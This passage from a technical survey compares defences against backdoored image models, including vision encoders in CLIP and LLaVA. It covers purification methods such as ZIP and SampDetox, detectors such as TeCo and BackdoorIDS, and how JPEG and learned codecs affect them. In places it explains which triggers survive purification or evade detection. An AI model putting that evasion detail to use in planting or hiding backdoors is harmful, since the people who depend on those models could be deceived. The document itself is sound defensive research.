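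Some backdoors will pass this check. Duan and colleagues also built a version that needs both a secret trigger on the picture and JPEG compression afterwards, so compressing clean pictures does not activate it. A deferred backdoor also passes, because it still needs its trigger after fine-tuning. To find either one this way, a tester would have to know or guess the trigger, add it to test pictures, and then compress the pictures or fine-tune the model.

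## Using compression, noise and denoising as a defence

Compression activates a few specially built backdoors, but compression, noise and blur all disable many ordinary triggers. A defender can therefore compress, blur or add noise to every image before passing it to the model. This defence, called purification, requires no knowledge of the trigger, the training data or the model's weights, so it suits people who can only query someone else's model.

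Processing an image to disable a trigger also damages the rest of the image. JPEG compression at quality 50 largely disabled Xue and colleagues' noise trigger but not their logo trigger. To disable the logo, a defender would have to compress harder, and the model would then misclassify more clean images. *Mask and Restore* (2023) reports that stronger blurring and shrinking likewise disable more triggers but lower clean accuracy.

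Papers on purification report poisoned accuracy, the share of purified triggered pictures that get their true label, as well as ASR and clean accuracy. This is because a purifier could damage every triggered stop sign so badly that the model answered "no entry", in which case ASR would be 0% but the answers would still be wrong.

### Moving, shrinking and blurring

In 2020, Li, Zhai and colleagues proposed two simple defences in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*. One flips the image from left to right. The other, ShrinkPad, shrinks the image by a few pixels, places it at random within a frame of the original size, and fills the rest with black.

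Flipping and ShrinkPad both move the trigger. In a typical BadNets attack, the patch is in the same corner of every poisoned training picture, so nothing in training teaches the model to respond to it elsewhere. The clean training pictures show objects in many positions, so the model usually still recognises them after a small shift. If ShrinkPad shrinks a 32-pixel picture to 28 pixels, a 3 by 3 patch becomes a blurred square about 2.6 pixels wide and can end up 4 pixels from its usual place both horizontally and vertically. Flipping is unsuitable for some tasks, since it turns a "turn left" sign into "turn right".

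*Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested ShrinkPad and plain blurring on CIFAR-10. Each table cell gives the attack success rate (ASR), then clean accuracy.

| Attack | No defence | ShrinkPad | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.98% / 82.31% | 9.34% / 62.89% | 21.78% / 58.19% |
| Blended | 99.96% / 80.26% | 2.28% / 58.97% | 3.04% / 55.91% |
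| PhysicalBA | 98.73% / 85.30% | 90.50% / 82.84% | 1.09% / 41.84% |

ShrinkPad disabled most BadNets and blended triggers but lowered clean accuracy by about 20 points. It barely affected PhysicalBA, which Li, Zhai and colleagues introduced in 2021. That attack trains the model on moved and resized triggers, so moving the trigger again makes little difference.

### ZIP: blurring, then generating new detail

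Shi and colleagues' own method, ZIP, tries to recover the accuracy that blurring costs. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise from pictures. The training process adds noise to photographs in many small steps. After *t* steps, a picture x₀ has become

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · z

where z is Gaussian noise and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as *t* grows. The network learns to estimate the noise in x_t. It can then start from pure noise, remove a little at a time, and end with a new picture similar to its training photographs.

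ZIP works as follows:

1. It blurs the incoming picture by averaging small squares of pixels. For CIFAR-10, it also makes a greyscale version.
2. It starts the diffusion model from pure noise.
3. At each denoising step, it replaces the coarse content of the emerging picture with the coarse content of the blurred one. The diffusion model supplies the fine detail.
4. It relaxes this constraint towards the end, because the blurred picture may still contain part of the trigger.

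If A is the averaging and A† enlarges the result to full size again, any picture x is the sum of two parts:

x = A†Ax + (I − A†A)x

ZIP keeps the part of the image that survives the blur and uses a diffusion model to replace the detail that the blur removes. It restores the subject because the outline and main colours survive, and the model has learned what detail usually accompanies such shapes. The model has not learned the trigger's detail, so it is unlikely to generate that detail again.

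The coarse part of a trigger is harder to remove. Shi and colleagues show that without step 4 the result is the sum of the clean picture, the blurred trigger A†Ap and an error confined to fine detail. A one-pixel checkerboard disappears, as it does when an image is shrunk, but a white square much larger than the square blocks of pixels being averaged keeps its full brightness except near its edges.

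On the CIFAR-10 models in the table above, ZIP left an ASR of 5.53% for BadNets, 7.75% for the blended trigger and 4.33% for PhysicalBA. Clean accuracy fell by 3 to 8 points, far less than with blurring alone. Poisoned accuracy was about 80% for the two patch triggers but 57.98% for the blended trigger, so many images with the blended trigger were still misclassified even though the attack had failed.

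Stronger blur does not always improve the defence. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, Shi and colleagues blurred images by averaging squares 2, 4 and 8 pixels wide. ASR for the blended trigger was 26.11%, 8.35% and 7.69%. Going from 4 to 8 pixels lowered ASR by less than a point and reduced clean accuracy by about 10 points. For BadNets, the strongest blur raised ASR from 7.15% to 13.41%, perhaps because the model mislabelled more of the damaged pictures as the target class.

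### SampDetox: light noise everywhere, heavy noise in places

*SampDetox* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) starts from a comparison of ten attacks on CIFAR-10. The researchers added increasing amounts of noise to triggered pictures until the model's answer changed. Triggers that barely altered the picture failed under light noise, and those that withstood heavy noise were easy to see. The method treats the two kinds differently:

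1. It adds 20 steps of noise to the whole picture.
2. It removes the noise with a diffusion model.
3. It compares the result with the original, pixel by pixel, using a standard measure of visual similarity. A conspicuous patch should have changed more than its surroundings, because the diffusion model does not reproduce it well.
4. It adds noise again, up to 120 steps where the difference is largest and little where there is none, and denoises those areas.

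With the most common noise schedule, 20 steps add noise with a σ of about 10 grey levels, and 120 steps about 48. Yang, Jia and colleagues prove that each added step makes the noisy versions of a clean picture and its triggered copy statistically more alike, but light noise does not make them identical. By the earlier formula, a checkerboard of 2 grey levels covering a 32 by 32 picture still has a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 × 32 / 10, or 6.4, after 20 steps, so someone who knew the pattern could find it. The diffusion model is not given the pattern, and it tends to remove faint pixel-level texture along with the noise because the texture resembles the noise it was trained to remove.

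Denoising mainly helps preserve accuracy. Adding the noise without removing it reduced ASR for BadNets to 3.93%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.00% to 56.25%. With the full method, ASR was 2.11% and clean accuracy was 89.57%. The second round of noise helps against strong triggers. For SIG, which lays visible stripes over the picture, ASR was 92.33% after the first round and 11.03% after both, though the model still classified only 65.06% of the striped pictures correctly.

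### The results on larger pictures

Huang and colleagues tested both methods in 2026 on classifiers and a captioning model built on backdoored vision encoders. CLIP is an encoder trained to match pictures with text, and a vision transformer is a network that processes a picture as a grid of patches. Each cell gives ASR first and clean accuracy second. The last row replaces accuracy with CIDEr, a score for caption quality.

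| Model and pictures | Trigger | No defence | ZIP | SampDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, house numbers, 32 pixels | White square, 10 by 10 | 99.48% / 79.11% | 15.89% / 62.15% | 11.38% / 63.52% |
| ResNet-34, GTSRB, 32 pixels | White square, 10 by 10 | 83.05% / 74.99% | 21.22% / 61.97% | 14.37% / 60.89% |
| CLIP ResNet-50, ImageNet, 224 pixels | Optimised patch, 32 by 32 | 99.61% / 57.48% | 48.26% / 45.22% | 32.18% / 48.98% |
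| CLIP vision transformer, ImageNet, 224 pixels | Optimised patch, 32 by 32 | 99.99% / 61.39% | 54.68% / 47.54% | 46.57% / 49.34% |
| LLaVA-1.5, COCO captions, 336 pixels | Optimised pattern over the whole picture | 99.00% / 85.30 | 82.00% / 72.32 | 44.00% / 67.59 |

Purification removed most of the attack on small images but much less of it on large ones, and it lowered accuracy by 8.5 to 17 points in all cases. These losses are larger than those the two original papers report for CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, a detector, and may have had little reason to tune the two purification methods.

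The gap may be wider than it looks. The target label for the house numbers was "1", the most common digit in that dataset, and after purification the classifier was wrong on more than a third of clean pictures, so some of the remaining 11% to 16% is probably ordinary error. Ordinary error cannot explain the 54.68% on ImageNet, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

Several things differ between the small and large pictures, so the experiment cannot show which of them caused the gap. The network's design probably accounts for only part of it, since ASR differed by 6 points for ZIP and 14 for SampDetox between the two CLIP encoders, which faced the same type of attack on the same pictures. The share of the picture that the trigger covers does not explain the gap, because the white square fills about 10% of its picture and the optimised patch only 2%.

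The number of pixels is a more likely explanation. Averaging squares of a few pixels removes much of the structure in a picture 32 pixels wide, but little in one 224 pixels wide, where a 1,024-pixel patch keeps most of its shape. The attackers had also optimised the triggers on the larger pictures for the encoder, whereas the white square was a fixed design.

Results from a different attack on CLIP also suggest that the trigger matters more than the encoder. In *SemPurify*, Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) used nearly invisible noise as the trigger. On Caltech101, a set of object photographs, ASR fell from 98.30% to 1.10% with ZIP and 0.33% with SampDetox, while clean accuracy fell by less than 2 points. This attack and the one in Huang and colleagues' results are both called BadCLIP, so readers could easily think the two sets of results contradict each other. For captioning, *BadToken* (2025)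 also found that ZIP left enough of the trigger in the picture to activate a backdoor in LLaVA, particularly when the trigger was a patch.

Results conflict even for BadNets on CIFAR-10. *Lite-BD* (2026) reports an ASR of 100% after ZIP and 98.8% after SampDetox, compared with 5.53% and 2.11% in the original papers. Trigger size could explain some of the difference. In *Beyond Small Patches*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) measured an ASR after ZIP of 5.56% with a 3 by 3 trigger and 39.12% with a 7 by 7 one, which fits the calculation above that large solid shapes survive the blur. But ZIP did fairly well against Huang and colleagues' 10 by 10 square, so size doesn't explain everything. Settings probably differed too, because SampDetox lowered clean accuracy by almost 19 points in *Lite-BD* and by less than 3 in its own paper.

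### Newer designs

*BDFirewall* (2025) attributes ZIP's failures to applying the same treatment to every trigger. Three methods from 2026 try to avoid this by combining many treatments, guiding the repair, or changing only suspicious regions.

*ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) protects object detectors. It makes 45 damaged copies of each picture, using 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and JPEG, at three strengths. A diffusion model restores every copy, and the object detector runs on all of them. ODPure then groups boxes that have the same label and nearly the same position, discards any group with fewer than about ten boxes, and keeps the most confident box from each of the others. The method relies on triggers failing under some corruptions, while real objects remain detectable under most.

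The main trigger was a half-transparent chessboard. On COCO with the YOLOv5 detector, ODPure reduced the ASR of a mislabelling attack from 94.6% to 1.5% and raised mean average precision on the attacked pictures from 0.4% to 52.0%, close to the 52.8% of a clean model. ZIP achieved a similar ASR of 2.8%, but its mean average precision was only 30.6%. For an attack that makes the detector report nonexistent objects, ODPure reduced ASR from 99.8% to zero. It was less successful when the trigger made objects disappear, with 25.4% of attacks still succeeding.

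These results depend on restoration, without which the ASR of the disappearance attack was 94.5%, even with all 45 copies and the grouping step. ODPure is weakest against solid-patch triggers. With a white square as the trigger, the mislabelling attack still succeeded 62.3% of the time, probably because the corruptions barely change a plain square and the diffusion model then restores it as part of the scene. The method also takes about 15 seconds per image on a single graphics card.

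SemPurify blurs the picture as ZIP does but gives the diffusion model more information for the repair. Before the picture is blurred, a separate image-tagging model produces words that describe it, such as "church" and "tower", and a list of numbers that captures finer visual features. A text-to-image diffusion model then uses both to rebuild the blurred picture. The defender has to trust the tagging model, since a backdoor in it could undermine the repair.

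On CIFAR-10, SemPurify left an average ASR of 1.19% over five attacks, slightly worse than SampDetox's 0.90%. But the model classified 85.00% of triggered pictures correctly after SemPurify, compared with 74.45% after SampDetox. SemPurify's description can also carry some of the trigger into the repaired picture. When Yu and colleagues blended a cartoon into Imagenette photographs, ASR was 0.31% when the description used only words and 6.11% when it used both words and numbers. Using only words was impractical because it reduced clean accuracy to 56.78%, compared with 79.36% for both.

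Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's method, TRIM, leaves most of the picture untouched. It divides the picture into regions with a segmentation model and skips any region that covers more than a quarter of the picture, because that is probably the main subject or the background. It then paints over the remaining regions one at a time, filling each from its surroundings, and runs the classifier again. If the label changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. Finally, it repairs all the marked regions of the original picture together.

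On CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced average ASR from 97.94% to 3.77%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.89% to 85.83%. On ImageNet-10, the reported average ASR fell from 78.45% to 5.06%, but one of the five attacks succeeded only 10.46% of the time without any defence. Across the other four attacks, the average fell from 95.45% to 4.85%.

These tests used triggers of 3 by 3 pixels, even for the attack labelled "Blended", so they may be weak evidence of how TRIM handles a pattern spread over the whole picture. TRIM's size limit would normally exclude a region that large. TRIM can also miss two triggers in one picture, because the label stays the same when it removes either one alone, although ASR was only 3.45% in the one two-trigger test. It may also remove a small subject, such as a distant road sign, because painting over the subject changes the label too.

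### Choosing a setting

Most purifiers have a strength setting, and a stronger one usually lowers both ASR and clean accuracy. Comparing two methods at arbitrary settings can therefore favour whichever damages the images more. It is better to set the largest acceptable drop in clean accuracy first, then find the lowest ASR that each method achieves within that limit.

Yang, Jia and colleagues varied the noise in SampDetox's first round, with the second round turned off, and averaged the results over five faint triggers on CIFAR-10. The ZIP row and the losses in this table are calculated from their results for the same five attacks. Clean accuracy without a defence averaged 92.77%.

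| Method | Clean accuracy | Loss in points | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SampDetox, 5 steps | 92.07% | 0.70 | 27.58% |
| SampDetox, 10 steps | 91.22% | 1.55 | 12.96% |
| SampDetox, 15 steps | 90.92% | 1.85 | 5.39% |
| SampDetox, 20 steps | 90.65% | 2.12 | 1.73% |
| SampDetox, 25 steps | 88.26% | 4.51 | 1.80% |
| SampDetox, 40 steps | 82.30% | 10.47 | 1.72% |
| ZIP | 87.47% | 5.30 | 6.38% |

ZIP appears twice as good as SampDetox at 10 steps, but it loses more than three times as much accuracy. If the operator accepts a loss of up to 6 points, ZIP and SampDetox at up to 25 steps both qualify. SampDetox has the lower ASR, and 20 steps is the sensible choice because more noise reduces accuracy without disabling more triggers. If the limit is 2 points, the best choice is SampDetox at 15 steps, with an ASR of 5.39%. ZIP loses too much accuracy at its current setting to meet this limit, though it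 might qualify with a weaker blur.

Small differences in this table mean little, because results elsewhere in the same paper for the individual attacks at 20 steps average 3.65%, not 1.73%. The comparison also favours SampDetox, whose designers tried many settings on these attacks but give only one result for ZIP. Operators should test every candidate defence at several strengths and choose by the result on the worst trigger as well as the average. They should also compare poisoned accuracy, because raising the maximum in SampDetox's second round from 120 to 250 steps left clean accuracy at about 92% but lowered poisoned accuracy from 85.22% to 77.03%.

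The ranking can reverse depending on the operator's pictures. In Yu and colleagues' tests on the traffic signs of GTSRB, ZIP lost 16.8 points of clean accuracy on average and SampDetox lost 46.1, so neither would meet a 6-point limit. BDMAE and DataElixir would. BDMAE, which masks and rebuilds suspicious regions, lost 0.7 points and left an ASR of 26.23%. DataElixir, which purifies only the pictures it flags, lost 3.3 points and left a lower ASR of 13.62%, but its poisoned accuracy, the share of triggered signs that got their true label, was only 34.34%, compared with 65.74% for BDMAE. If the operator could accept a loss of 8 points, SemPurify would be clearly better than both, with an ASR of 2.35% and a poisoned accuracy of 85.76%.

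## Detectors that corrupt the image or read its frequencies

Some detectors damage a picture, much as purifiers do to stop a trigger from working, and record how the model's answer changes, because triggered and clean pictures may react differently. Others never run the model and look for frequencies that are unusual in photographs. Compression and noise affect the evidence that both kinds use, so their results depend on what happened to a picture before it reached the detector.

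### How TeCo scores a picture

Liu and colleagues named their 2023 detector TeCo, short for test-time corruption robustness consistency evaluation. It needs only the model's final label for each picture, so a defender can use it on a service that reveals neither its weights nor its confidence scores. It works like this:

1. Run the model on the incoming picture and note the label.
2. Apply one kind of corruption to the picture at severity 1 and run the model again. If the label stays the same, try severity 2, and so on up to 5.
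3. Record the severity at which the label first changes, or 6 if it never does.
4. Do the same for 14 other kinds of corruption.
5. Calculate the standard deviation of the 15 recorded numbers, and flag the picture if it exceeds a threshold.

If the recorded severities are L₁ to L₁₅ and their mean is L̄, the score is

√( Σ (L_k − L̄)² / 15 )

The corruptions come from a standard image-robustness benchmark and include JPEG compression and three kinds of noise. Checking one image takes 16 to 76 runs of the model.

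Suppose the traffic-sign classifier receives a clean picture of a stop sign and a copy with a faint, finely detailed trigger. The severities in this table are invented.

| Corruptions | Clean picture | Triggered picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, shot and impulse noise | 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 1 |
| Defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur | 4, 3, 4, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Snow, frost, fog, brightness | 3, 3, 4, 5 | 5, 4, 6, 6 |
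| Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 5, 2, 1, 1 |
| Mean | 3.67 | 2.60 |
| Standard deviation (the TeCo score) | 0.60 | 1.93 |

The clean picture's label changes when the damage hides the stop sign. The triggered picture is first labeled "speed limit", and that label changes when the damage disables the trigger. With a threshold of 1, TeCo flags only the triggered picture.

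The score depends on how much the severities vary, not on how high they are. A trigger that survived every corruption at every severity would have fifteen 6s and a score of zero. A trigger that failed at severity 1 under every corruption would also score zero.

### Why triggers react unevenly

Liu and colleagues first noticed the effect in whole test sets. They plotted a backdoored model's clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) against corruption severity, with one curve for each type of corruption. Most of the accuracy curves lay close together, while the ASR curves spread apart.

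They think the difference comes from how much information the model uses. A stop sign has a shape, colours, edges and lettering, and most corruptions gradually damage some of these. Poisoned training leads the model to rely instead on the trigger, which is usually a much simpler pattern. A corruption that destroys that pattern ends the attack at once, and one that leaves it intact has little effect. This fits the earlier calculations, in which averaging neighbouring pixels erased a one-pixel checkerboard. Lowering the contrast would only make it fainter.

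One of Liu and colleagues' results fits less well with the idea that clean pictures react evenly to corruption because they are complex. When they applied a threshold chosen on a backdoored GTSRB model to a clean model, TeCo flagged about 55% of clean pictures. If complexity were the cause, clean pictures should react evenly in a clean model too, so the evenness may be partly a side effect of training a backdoor. Liu and colleagues suggest using this to diagnose models, since many false alarms on known clean pictures would indicate that the model has no backdoor. Without that check, an operator running a clean model could reject about half of all ordinary pictures.

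They also tested which corruptions matter, averaging over attacks, datasets and models.

| Corruptions used | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.780 |
| Blur only | 0.661 |
| Weather and brightness only | 0.637 |
| Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG only | 0.536 |
| Noise and blur | 0.906 |
| All except noise | 0.771 |
| All except the group with JPEG | 0.938 |
| All 15 | 0.945 |

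Combining noise with any one other group of corruptions gave an AUROC of at least 0.90, while no pair without noise exceeded 0.76. Most of TeCo's signal therefore seems to come from the difference between how a trigger reacts to noise and how it reacts to other corruptions. JPEG adds little, at least when the other corruptions are present.

### TeCo's results in 2023

Liu and colleagues tested TeCo on seven attacks, including BadNets, the blended trigger, WaNet and SSBA. They used five datasets and four network designs, and poisoned 10% of the training images. TeCo's average AUROC was 0.943, compared with about 0.85 for the frequency detector described below and 0.69 for STRIP. TeCo was also more consistent, with a lowest AUROC of 0.682, for BadNets on CIFAR-10 with a small transformer network, while STRIP fell below 0.5 for several attacks.

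These were strong results for a method that needs so little access. But an operator has to pick one threshold, and when it was set to 1 for every attack, dataset and model, average accuracy was only about 0.79. The test sets were about half clean and half triggered, so random guessing would have scored about 0.5.

The gap was largest on Tiny ImageNet, where TeCo with a convolutional network had an AUROC of 0.969 but an accuracy of 0.65 at a threshold of 1. When Liu and colleagues instead set the threshold to the average score of ten clean pictures, accuracy rose to 0.96 on Tiny ImageNet and about 0.90 overall. TeCo had ranked the Tiny ImageNet pictures well, but the fixed threshold was wrong for that dataset. A defender can run TeCo without any clean pictures, but it is better to have a few for setting the threshold.

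TeCo did worse on all-to-all attacks, in which the target label depends on the picture's true class. On the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, its average AUROC was 0.775, against 0.940 for single-target attacks on the same network. This is probably because the model must recognise both the trigger and the sign to output the attacker's label. Damage to the sign then also changes the label, so the triggered picture responds to corruption more like a clean one.

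### Later tests of TeCo

Other researchers have since used TeCo as a baseline, usually in papers that propose a competing detector. *IBD-PSC* (2024) reports average AUROCs for TeCo of 0.858 on CIFAR-10, 0.907 on GTSRB and 0.908 on pictures from 200 ImageNet classes. TeCo is still useful in these tests, but it detects some attacks poorly. Its AUROC for the blended trigger on CIFAR-10 was 0.675, although Liu and colleagues had measured 0.935 with a similar network. Its AUROC was 0.748 for PhysicalBA, the attack that trains the model on moved and resized triggers.

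TeCo has worked poorly on models that do not give one label per picture. In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025), its average AUROC was 0.578, little better than chance, over seven attacks on a YOLO object detector with COCO pictures. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) adapts TeCo to semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel. The adapted version counts an answer as changed once a standard measure of segmentation quality falls below a set level. It was ineffective in a test on 500 clean and 500 triggered pictures.

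A changed answer is harder to define in object detection and segmentation than in classification. A classifier's label switches at a definite corruption severity, but an object detector may lose one box and keep four others, and a segmentation map gets worse a few pixels at a time. Damage to the rest of the scene can also hide the corruption's effect on the trigger.

TeCo's score can even rank clean inputs as more suspicious than triggered ones. *STEP* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.228 on audio, where the corruptions disrupted clean speech more than they disrupted most of the triggers. A defender therefore needs to check, for each kind of model and data, that clean inputs respond evenly across corruptions. An attacker who knows about TeCo can also train a model to reduce the difference between clean and triggered inputs.

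### A detector trained on frequencies

The detector that Zeng and colleagues published in 2021 checks images without running the model it protects. It applies the DCT to the whole image, whereas JPEG applies it to blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. A 32 by 32 pixel image becomes 32 by 32 coefficients for each colour channel. A small neural network then classifies the coefficients as clean or altered.

To train that network, a defender needs clean pictures but no real triggers. Zeng and colleagues made altered copies of the clean pictures in five ways:

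- a white rectangle of random size and position
- a rectangle of random colour
- Gaussian noise
- a shadow of random shape
- a faint overlay of another picture from the dataset

These alterations imitate how attackers insert triggers, and like the triggers they tend to add high frequencies. Triggers made by a generative neural network also leave high-frequency traces, because the network enlarges a small internal map into a full picture, which produces regular fine patterns that photographs lack.

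The detector examines only the image, so it can flag a trigger that no longer works just as readily as an active one. It also learns in training to treat noise as a sign of tampering, so it would probably flag clean photographs taken in poor light.

Zeng and colleagues report an average detection rate of 98.5% for a classifier trained on image frequencies, which they computed with the discrete cosine transform (DCT). The average covers several triggers and three datasets, including PubFig, a set of photographs of public figures. A similar classifier trained on pixels detected only 1.38% of the CIFAR-10 images with the BadNets trigger, so the DCT helped.

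They give detection rates and overall accuracy but no false positive rates. The last column of this table contains false positive rates calculated from those figures, given that half of the test images were clean.

| Detector trained on | Tested on | BadNets detected | Blended detected | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 90.50% | 96.30% | 2% |
| GTSRB | GTSRB | 92.55% | 99.43% | 12% |
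| PubFig | PubFig | 96.94% | 100% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 99.61% | 96.18% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10, then 200 pictures from GTSRB | GTSRB | 95.95% | 45.67% | 17% |

The detector trained on CIFAR-10 found almost every trigger on traffic signs, but only because it flagged most of the signs. How much fine detail is unusual depends on the pictures. Further training on 100 clean signs and 100 altered ones removed most of the false alarms, but the detector then missed more than half of the blended triggers. Similar training on a set of Chinese traffic signs worked without this side effect. The detector's performance also varies with image size.

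Triggers without strong high frequencies are harder to detect. The detector caught 55.31% of GTSRB images with the smooth trigger that Zeng and colleagues computed, and 85.53% after they trained it on examples of that trigger.

The detector misses almost all WaNet pictures, because WaNet's smooth warp moves existing pixels and adds little fine detail. When Liu and colleagues retested the detector, it flagged fewer than 5% of WaNet pictures on each of five datasets. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 3.74% of WaNet pictures and 3.09% of clean ones, so it hardly distinguished between them.

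The same retest shows how much the threshold matters. In its original mode, the detector flagged 54.41% of CIFAR-10 pictures with a smooth trigger, but its scores separated those pictures from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.886. Most of the triggered pictures scored as more suspicious than clean ones, though often not by enough to cross the threshold.

### A frequency detector on pictures from a codec

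In 2026, Li and colleagues tested whether frequencies still reveal a trigger after encoding. Their simpler detector takes each picture's Fourier transform, which is closely related to the DCT, and keeps the logarithm of each frequency's strength. A linear classifier then adds up these values with learned weights.

They tested it on three triggers that had survived the codec. Two were encoding triggers, which leave more fine detail in some squares of a grid than in others. One used a coarse 2 by 2 grid and the other a fine 8 by 8 grid. The third was the preserved FTrojan trigger. Balanced accuracy averages the share of triggered pictures flagged and the share of clean pictures passed, so 50% is chance.

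| Detector trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding trigger, coarse | Encoding trigger, coarse | 86.9% |
| Encoding trigger, fine | Encoding trigger, fine | 71.0% |
| FTrojan, preserved | FTrojan, preserved | 58.7% |
| Encoding trigger, fine | Encoding trigger, coarse | 60.5% |
| Encoding trigger, fine | FTrojan, preserved | 52.5% |

The first three rows show the favourable case, where the defender already has examples of the trigger. Even an accuracy of 86.9% would be too low for screening ordinary traffic. If one picture in 1,000 has a trigger and the detector is equally accurate on pictures with and without one, then for every 1,000 pictures it would raise about 131 false alarms and have an 86.9% chance of catching the one with the trigger. When the trigger differed from the training examples, the detector did little better than chance.

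The backdoored classifiers recognized these triggers more reliably than the detector did. On GTSRB, without any recompression, ASR was 100% for the fine encoding trigger and 89.34% for the preserved FTrojan trigger. The difference may be partly because the strength of a wave describes the whole picture and doesn't show where the detail is. An encoding trigger consists largely of the location of detail, and this detector discards most of that information.

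The experiment does not compare the results with those for uncompressed pictures, so it does not measure how much the codec reduced detection. It also does not test Zeng and colleagues' detector, which uses a more flexible network for small pictures and trains on artificial alterations. Li and colleagues caution that a detector designed for such triggers might do better.

### What compression removes and what it adds

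JPEG compression removes much of the high-frequency content that a frequency detector needs. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), a paper on protecting photographs from misuse in deepfakes, measured how much of each DCT coefficient remained after compression. At quality 50, the highest-frequency coefficients kept 15–20% of their strength, while the low-frequency ones kept about 80–90%.

Researchers have studied the effect of JPEG more closely for detectors of AI-generated pictures, many of which also look for high-frequency traces. *CO-SPY* (2025) compares the average frequencies of 500 real and 500 generated pictures and finds that JPEG greatly reduces the difference between them. In *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), rebuilding real photographs with a neural network left an excess of very high frequencies. JPEG weakened that excess at every step from quality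 90 down to 60, but the excess was still visible in the averages at 60. However, an average over many pictures can show a trace too weak to identify in any one of them.

*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) studies images altered to turn into a different picture when software shrinks them. In that study, strong JPEG compression harmed frequency-based detection more when the attacker had changed only part of the image, because such changes left weaker traces to begin with.

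Compression also leaves its own traces. *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (Bergmann, Brand and Riess, 2025) lists several that earlier researchers found in ordinary JPEGs, including the edges of the 8 by 8 blocks, marks of rounding, and a fine periodic pattern from chroma subsampling. The jumps at block edges repeat every 8 pixels, so they produce regularly spaced peaks in the whole picture's frequency spectrum. In a DCT of a picture 32 pixels wide, those peaks are at positions 8, 16 and 24, and the last is well inside the high-frequency range that a trigger detector examines.

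Heavier compression does not always strengthen such traces. Bergmann and colleagues measured how closely the fine detail in the red, green and blue channels matched. The match was slightly closer after JPEG compression at quality 100 and closer still at quality 50, but the effect weakened at qualities 20 and 5. They suspect that heavy rounding separates the channels again. A detector that copes with light and heavy compression could therefore fail at levels in between.

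Learned codecs can also make detectors of generated pictures flag real ones, because the codecs' decoders enlarge internal maps much as image generators do. Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024), in *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, tested nine such detectors on files from JPEG AI, a learned codec that became an international standard in 2025. At the strongest compression, 0.12 bits per pixel, every detector raised more false alarms. One flagged 3% of real pictures before compression, 8% at 1 bit per pixel and 96% at 0.12.

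At the strongest setting, that detector also missed only 4% of generated pictures instead of 54%, but this was because it flagged almost everything. Its balanced accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. Ordinary JPEG had roughly the opposite effect on such detectors. A backdoor detector that relies on high frequencies could likewise miss triggers in JPEGs and flag clean pictures from a learned codec. Training it on clean pictures from the same codec might reduce the false alarms, although Bergmann and colleagues note that retraining on JPEG AI pictures did not help detectors of generated images very much. Retraining also cannot recover evidence that the codec has erased.

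Earlier compression can change TeCo's score even though TeCo does not look for traces in the picture. Suppose a website compresses the triggered stop sign from the example and weakens the trigger without disabling it, so that each corruption changes the label three severity levels sooner, or at level 1 if it cannot go lower. The eleven corruptions that used to disable the trigger at severity 1, 2 or 4 now all do so at 1, snow and contrast at 2, and fog and brightness at 3. The standard deviation falls from 1.93 to 0.71, which is close to the clean picture's 0.60 and below the threshold of 1. TeCo therefore lets the picture through, although the model still labels it "speed limit".

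## Testing a detector on compressed and noisy images

Huang and colleagues tested BackdoorIDS, their 2026 detector, on noisy images and on JPEGs of varying quality. The detection rate dropped in one case where the trigger had stopped working and in another where the detector itself may have failed, so a drop in the rate does not show which of the two happened.

### How BackdoorIDS works

BackdoorIDS protects vision encoders. It masks more and more of the picture and tracks changes in the embedding, the list of numbers that the encoder produces:

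1. Divide the picture into a grid of 16 by 16 cells. Each cell is 2 pixels wide in a 32-pixel picture and 14 pixels wide in a 224-pixel one.
2. Mask the cells one at a time in random order, keeping a copy of the picture after each step. Stop once three quarters of the cells are masked, because beyond that point the embeddings of clean pictures also change sharply.
3. Run every copy through the encoder.
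4. Average the distances between the first five embeddings, which come from the almost complete picture, and multiply the average by a scaling factor *s*. The result is a radius.
5. Cluster all the embeddings with DBSCAN, a standard algorithm that joins points into one cluster if a chain of close neighbours connects them, with no step in the chain longer than the radius.
6. Flag the picture if there is more than one cluster.

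The distance between two embeddings *a* and *b* is 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is zero when they point in the same direction. Huang and colleagues set *s* to 5 for small ResNet encoders and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA.

The method depends on an active trigger dominating the embedding. Suppose *s* is 5 and the first five embeddings of a clean stop sign are 0.004 apart on average, so the radius is 0.02. Each further masking step moves the embedding by about 0.005, which is within the radius, so all the copies form one chain. If the sign has an active trigger, masking a few cells elsewhere barely changes the embedding. The first five embeddings are then only 0.0002 apart on average, and the radius is 0.001. When the mask has covered about half of the trigger, the backdoor switches off and the embedding jumps by 0.3. This is much larger than the radius, so the chain breaks and BackdoorIDS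 flags the picture.

As with STRIP, a picture whose trigger no longer works should pass, because its embedding never jumps.

### Results on unprocessed pictures

Huang and colleagues added triggers to 5% of the images in each test set. BadEncoder and Drupe use a plain white square, BadCLIP uses an optimised patch, and BadVision uses an optimised pattern that covers the whole image.

| Attack | Encoder and pictures | Triggered / clean pictures | TPR | FPR |
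|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18, house numbers | 1,302 / 24,730 | 95.78% | 17.38% |
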